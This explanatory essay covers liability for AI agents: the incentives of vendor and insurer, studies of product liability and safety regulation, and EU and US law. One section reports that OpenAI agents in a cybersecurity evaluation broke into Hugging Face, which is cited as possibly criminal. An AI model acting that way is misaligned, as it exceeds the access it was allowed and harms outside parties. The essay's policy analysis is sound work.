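Suppose a serious failure costs outsiders $10m that nobody compensates, on top of the insurer's own $10m. The companies' efforts don't change, because their own loss is the same, but the efficient efforts double. The vendor's efficient effort is where 200v = 20, so v is 0.10, and the insurer's is where 600b = 20, so b is about 0.033. Together these efforts would remove more risk than the safer kind of model has, so the table uses the riskier kind, with p0 at 0.22. Total cost includes both losses and both companies' safety work.

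| Who pays | Vendor's risk reduction (v) | Insurer's risk reduction (b) | Yearly chance of failure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient efforts | 0.100 | 0.033 | 8.7% | $3.07m |
| Outsiders unpaid, 75% warranty | 0.038 | 0.004 | 17.8% | $3.71m |
| Outsiders unpaid, $0.5m cap | 0.003 | 0.016 | 20.2% | $4.11m |
| Insurer pays outsiders, $0.5m cap | 0.003 | 0.033 | 18.5% | $4.02m |
| Insurer pays outsiders, vendor covers 75% of both losses | 0.075 | 0.008 | 13.7% | $3.32m |
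| Vendor pays outsiders, no warranty | 0.050 | 0.017 | 15.3% | $3.40m |
| Vendor pays outsiders, insurer reimburses it | 0 | 0.033 | 18.7% | $4.07m |

(At this level of risk nobody should run the agent for $1.2m a year, so only the differences between the rows matter.)

Better information would not raise effort to the efficient level. Even if the two companies could see and enforce everything, they would aim only for their original benchmark, which is half that level here.

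Companies may also decide to use the agent when it does more harm than good overall. If they don't know which kind of model they have, they will put p0 at 0.10 and use the agent, because the 75% warranty leaves them $0.471m a year better off together. The yearly chance of failure is then 5.8%, and failures cost outsiders an average of $0.583m a year. The best contract available to the companies that signed it therefore causes a net loss of about $0.11m a year.

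Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to become widespread as agents get cheaper to run than to check. Firms that deploy unverified agents keep the gains, while the rest of society bears much of the risk.

### When the user should pay

Much of the economics of product liability concerns injuries to the buyer, which are easier to deal with because buyers will pay more for a product that is less likely to hurt them. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products that hurt someone else, such as a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, competing manufacturers each choose a price and a level of safety. Buyers see both, then decide how much to buy and how careful to be.

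Hay and Spier find that users alone should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Such users take proper care, demand safe products, and stop buying when the harm outweighs the benefit. An insurer that owed outsiders $10m would want the vendor to choose v = 0.10 and would pay for that work, so nobody would need to sue the vendor.

But the insurer can't see v. Making the insurer liable to outsiders while the vendor keeps its $0.5m cap reduces the total cost only from $4.11m to $4.02m. The insurer reviews more claims, but the vendor does no more than before. Similarly, developers in De Chiara and colleagues' model invested nothing in hidden accuracy when only users were liable. If the insurer can negotiate a warranty covering 75% of both losses, the total cost falls to $3.32m.

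User liability also fails if the user can't pay. In that case, Hay and Spier recommend "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the user pays what it can and the manufacturer owes the rest. Suppose a small claims firm that can see the vendor's safety work buys the agent, but can pay only $4m of the outsiders' $10m loss. With user liability alone, the firm would want v to be only 0.07, because it and the vendor would together face $14m of the $20m total loss. If the vendor owes the other $6m, the two companies face the full loss and v returns to 0.10. The claims firm still does too little itself (b is 0.023), but the agent's price now reflects all the harm.

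This rule can backfire when the manufacturer can't tell dangerous users from safe ones. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01 but each cause $300 of harm that they can't pay for. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge at least $13 to cover production and the average harm. The safe buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. Without manufacturer liability, everyone would buy at $10 and society would be better off.

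A vendor that hosts its model is less exposed to this problem than a gun maker, because it can see roughly how each customer uses the agent, charge more for risky uses and cut off the worst offenders. A company that publishes its model's weights can't do any of these things.

### Providers that serve many firms

Hay and Spier end by asking how far up the supply chain liability should go. Timothy McVeigh's bomb in Oklahoma City used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, each from a different supplier. An AI agent may likewise combine a model from one company, adaptations from another and data from a third.

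*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider whose language model serves several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. The paper first assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

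But the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of this value. Suppose an improvement is worth $1m to ten firms together, and the provider can get half of that through flat subscription fees. The provider will make the improvement if it costs $0.4m but not if it costs $0.7m. The firms would gain by jointly paying the $0.7m, but each bargains separately. The problem is smaller when there are more firms, since one improvement then earns more fees. With enough firms, the provider may invest so much that the firms do no safety training themselves.

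Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, nobody's safety investment or profit changes, because the provider raises its access fees to cover its new costs. Adding new liability increases safety investment if the investment can prevent most of the accident costs. If it can't, the extra liability mainly makes the AI less profitable, and both the provider and the firms invest less.

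The result about moving liability depends on what the companies can see. Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate their fees, and in the version with provider liability they also bargain over their own safety work. In the claims example the work is hidden, so the division of liability changes the total cost, which is $3.40m if the vendor pays outsiders and $4.07m if the insurer reimburses the vendor, although the two companies together owe the same amount in both cases.

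Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, safer AI lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and the extra sales can cause more accidents. Counting the harm to consumers therefore doesn't always favor more safety investment.

### Weak safety rules

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on the wrong company can reduce safety. In their model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it. The two agree on how to share the revenue before either does any work.

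In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split revenue evenly and face no regulation, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50, leaving each with a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, and the even split stays in place. The creator can do nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to do all the work. The specialist earns only 0.005, but that is still better than abandoning the product. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the creator's profit rises to 0.245. By the same formulas, a weaker minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, reducing safety to 0.38.

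Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist alone will have this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Requirements on both companies can help everyone. For example, if the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked to do more, but neither could trust the other to do its share.

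In Tsoy's model, a minimum does not backfire in this way. It has no effect if it is below the level the market already provides, and a higher minimum never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using simplified cost functions and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

The order of events is probably at least as important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the creator secures its share of the revenue before deciding how much work to do. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its work first and negotiates afterwards, so the firms will pay it less if it leaves the work to them. A real AI vendor is somewhere in between, because it does much of its safety work after agreeing the year's fee but hopes to renew the contract. However, the vendor won't be rewarded at renewal for work the customer can't see. Backfiring is therefore a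 real concern for rules that regulate only the business using the AI, but neither model shows how large the effect would be in practice.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites this as behaviour that might be criminal if a human did it. Warranties and audit rights in OpenAI's contracts with its customers do not help a victim like Hugging Face. OpenAI was in effect both vendor and user, so there was no second company to divide the loss with.

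Such a victim has to rely on general law or a public authority. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court would have to decide which safeguards would have been adequate, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Strict liability would avoid the question, because the victim would have to prove only that the agents caused the loss and how large it was.

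### What European law overrides

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to give people injured by defective products a claim against companies that no contract term can remove or limit. It leaves companies much freer to divide the cost of these claims among themselves. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from December 9).

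| Contract term | Effect on an injured person's claim | Effect between the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap or "as is" disclaimer | None | Applies if national law allows it |
| Promise to reimburse the other company | None | Can decide who finally pays |
| "To the vendor's knowledge" | None | Limits what the vendor promised |
| Waiver of claims against a small software supplier | None | Stops the manufacturer that used the software from recovering its payment |

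The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. An injured person can recover the full amount from either. A vendor can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that another company, such as the insurer, contributed to the harm.

Several provisions help claimants when facts are hard to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

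A company can escape liability by proving that existing scientific and technical knowledge would not have revealed the defect. This test is much stricter than a knowledge qualifier, because a vendor that never tested its agent can't rely on its own ignorance if a known test would have found the defect. If the vendor controls the agent's updates, it also can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

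However, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A company such as Hugging Face couldn't claim under it, and a policyholder who lost only money because of a wrongful refusal couldn't either. A family might have a claim if the refusal left a leak unrepaired and the ceiling later collapsed, but it would have to show that a defect in the agent caused the damage. Much of the outsiders' $10m could therefore remain uncompensated unless national law provides another claim.

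The EU's AI Act regulates the contracts between companies more directly. Under Article 25(4), businesses that supply models, tools or services for "high-risk" AI systems must agree in writing what information and capabilities they will provide so that the system's maker can comply with the Act, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. When another provider modifies or integrates a high-risk system, the original provider stops being legally responsible as its provider but must cooperate with the new one, under an amendment described in a legal alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

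The amendments are in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows them alongside the original text. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the negotiators' deal postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

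The household claims agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. For high-risk systems, Article 25 can give a buyer information that the vendor would otherwise withhold, but it doesn't determine who pays after a failure.

### Limits under American law

In the United States, too, a liability cap ordinarily can't limit the claims of someone who never agreed to it. But that person needs a legal basis for a claim, and American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss. A policyholder would usually do better to sue the insurer for wrongly refusing an insurance claim than the vendor.

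State law also restricts what the two companies can agree. California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that this includes caps on damages for wilful injury. New York courts refuse to enforce caps in cases of gross negligence. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. Courts disagree about when software counts as goods. For an ordinary failure of the claims agent, with no fraud or gross negligence, an American court would probably enforce the $0.5m cap.

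Congress may change the legal position of people outside the contract. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article by Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. The article describes only one, the SAFE AI Act, as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

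### Compulsory liability and freedom of contract

Vendors and buyers have a good argument for choosing their own terms. The best division of a loss depends on what each side's safety work costs, which the companies know better than a legislature does. For example, if the insurer's work cost a third as much as the vendor's, the vendor's best share would be 25% instead of 75%.

That argument applies to how the two companies divide a loss, not to whether they can leave part of it with outsiders. A law can make the companies pay outsiders and still let them decide who bears the final cost. This is roughly the EU directive's approach, and it should work well when both sides negotiate carefully. Once the companies jointly owe outsiders the $10m, they have a reason to choose the arrangement with a total cost of $3.32m.

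Making the vendor liable to outsiders gives it a reason to do safety work, but standard terms can remove that reason by requiring the customer to reimburse the vendor. OpenAI's ordinary commercial terms include such a clause. A law that restricted these clauses for harm caused by the model itself would protect outsiders better than one that only invalidated liability caps, and it wouldn't need to set an exact share of liability for every contract.

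Reed and colleagues object to putting the whole burden on any one company in the supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and users know their own business but may never hear about those weaknesses. A single responsible company would be liable for things it could neither know nor control. (Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research.)

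The objection is stronger as a point about blame than about incentives, since a vendor that must pay for failures has a reason to prevent them even without knowing p0. But liability can't make a company prevent what it can't influence. If the insurer alone decides to switch off human review, making the vendor pay for the result mostly raises the fee. This is a reason to let the vendor recover money from the insurer when records show that the insurer caused the harm, as long as the policyholder doesn't have to wait for them to settle the dispute.

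Compulsory liability also adds litigation. Hay and Spier point out that extending it to manufacturers makes sense only if users leave enough harm uncompensated to justify that expense. The insurer in the claims example probably has enough money to compensate its policyholders, so suing the vendor as well might add little for them. The case for direct vendor liability is stronger when the buyer is a small firm with few assets, but if the vendor also has few assets, its liability would mean little without insurance or a deposit.
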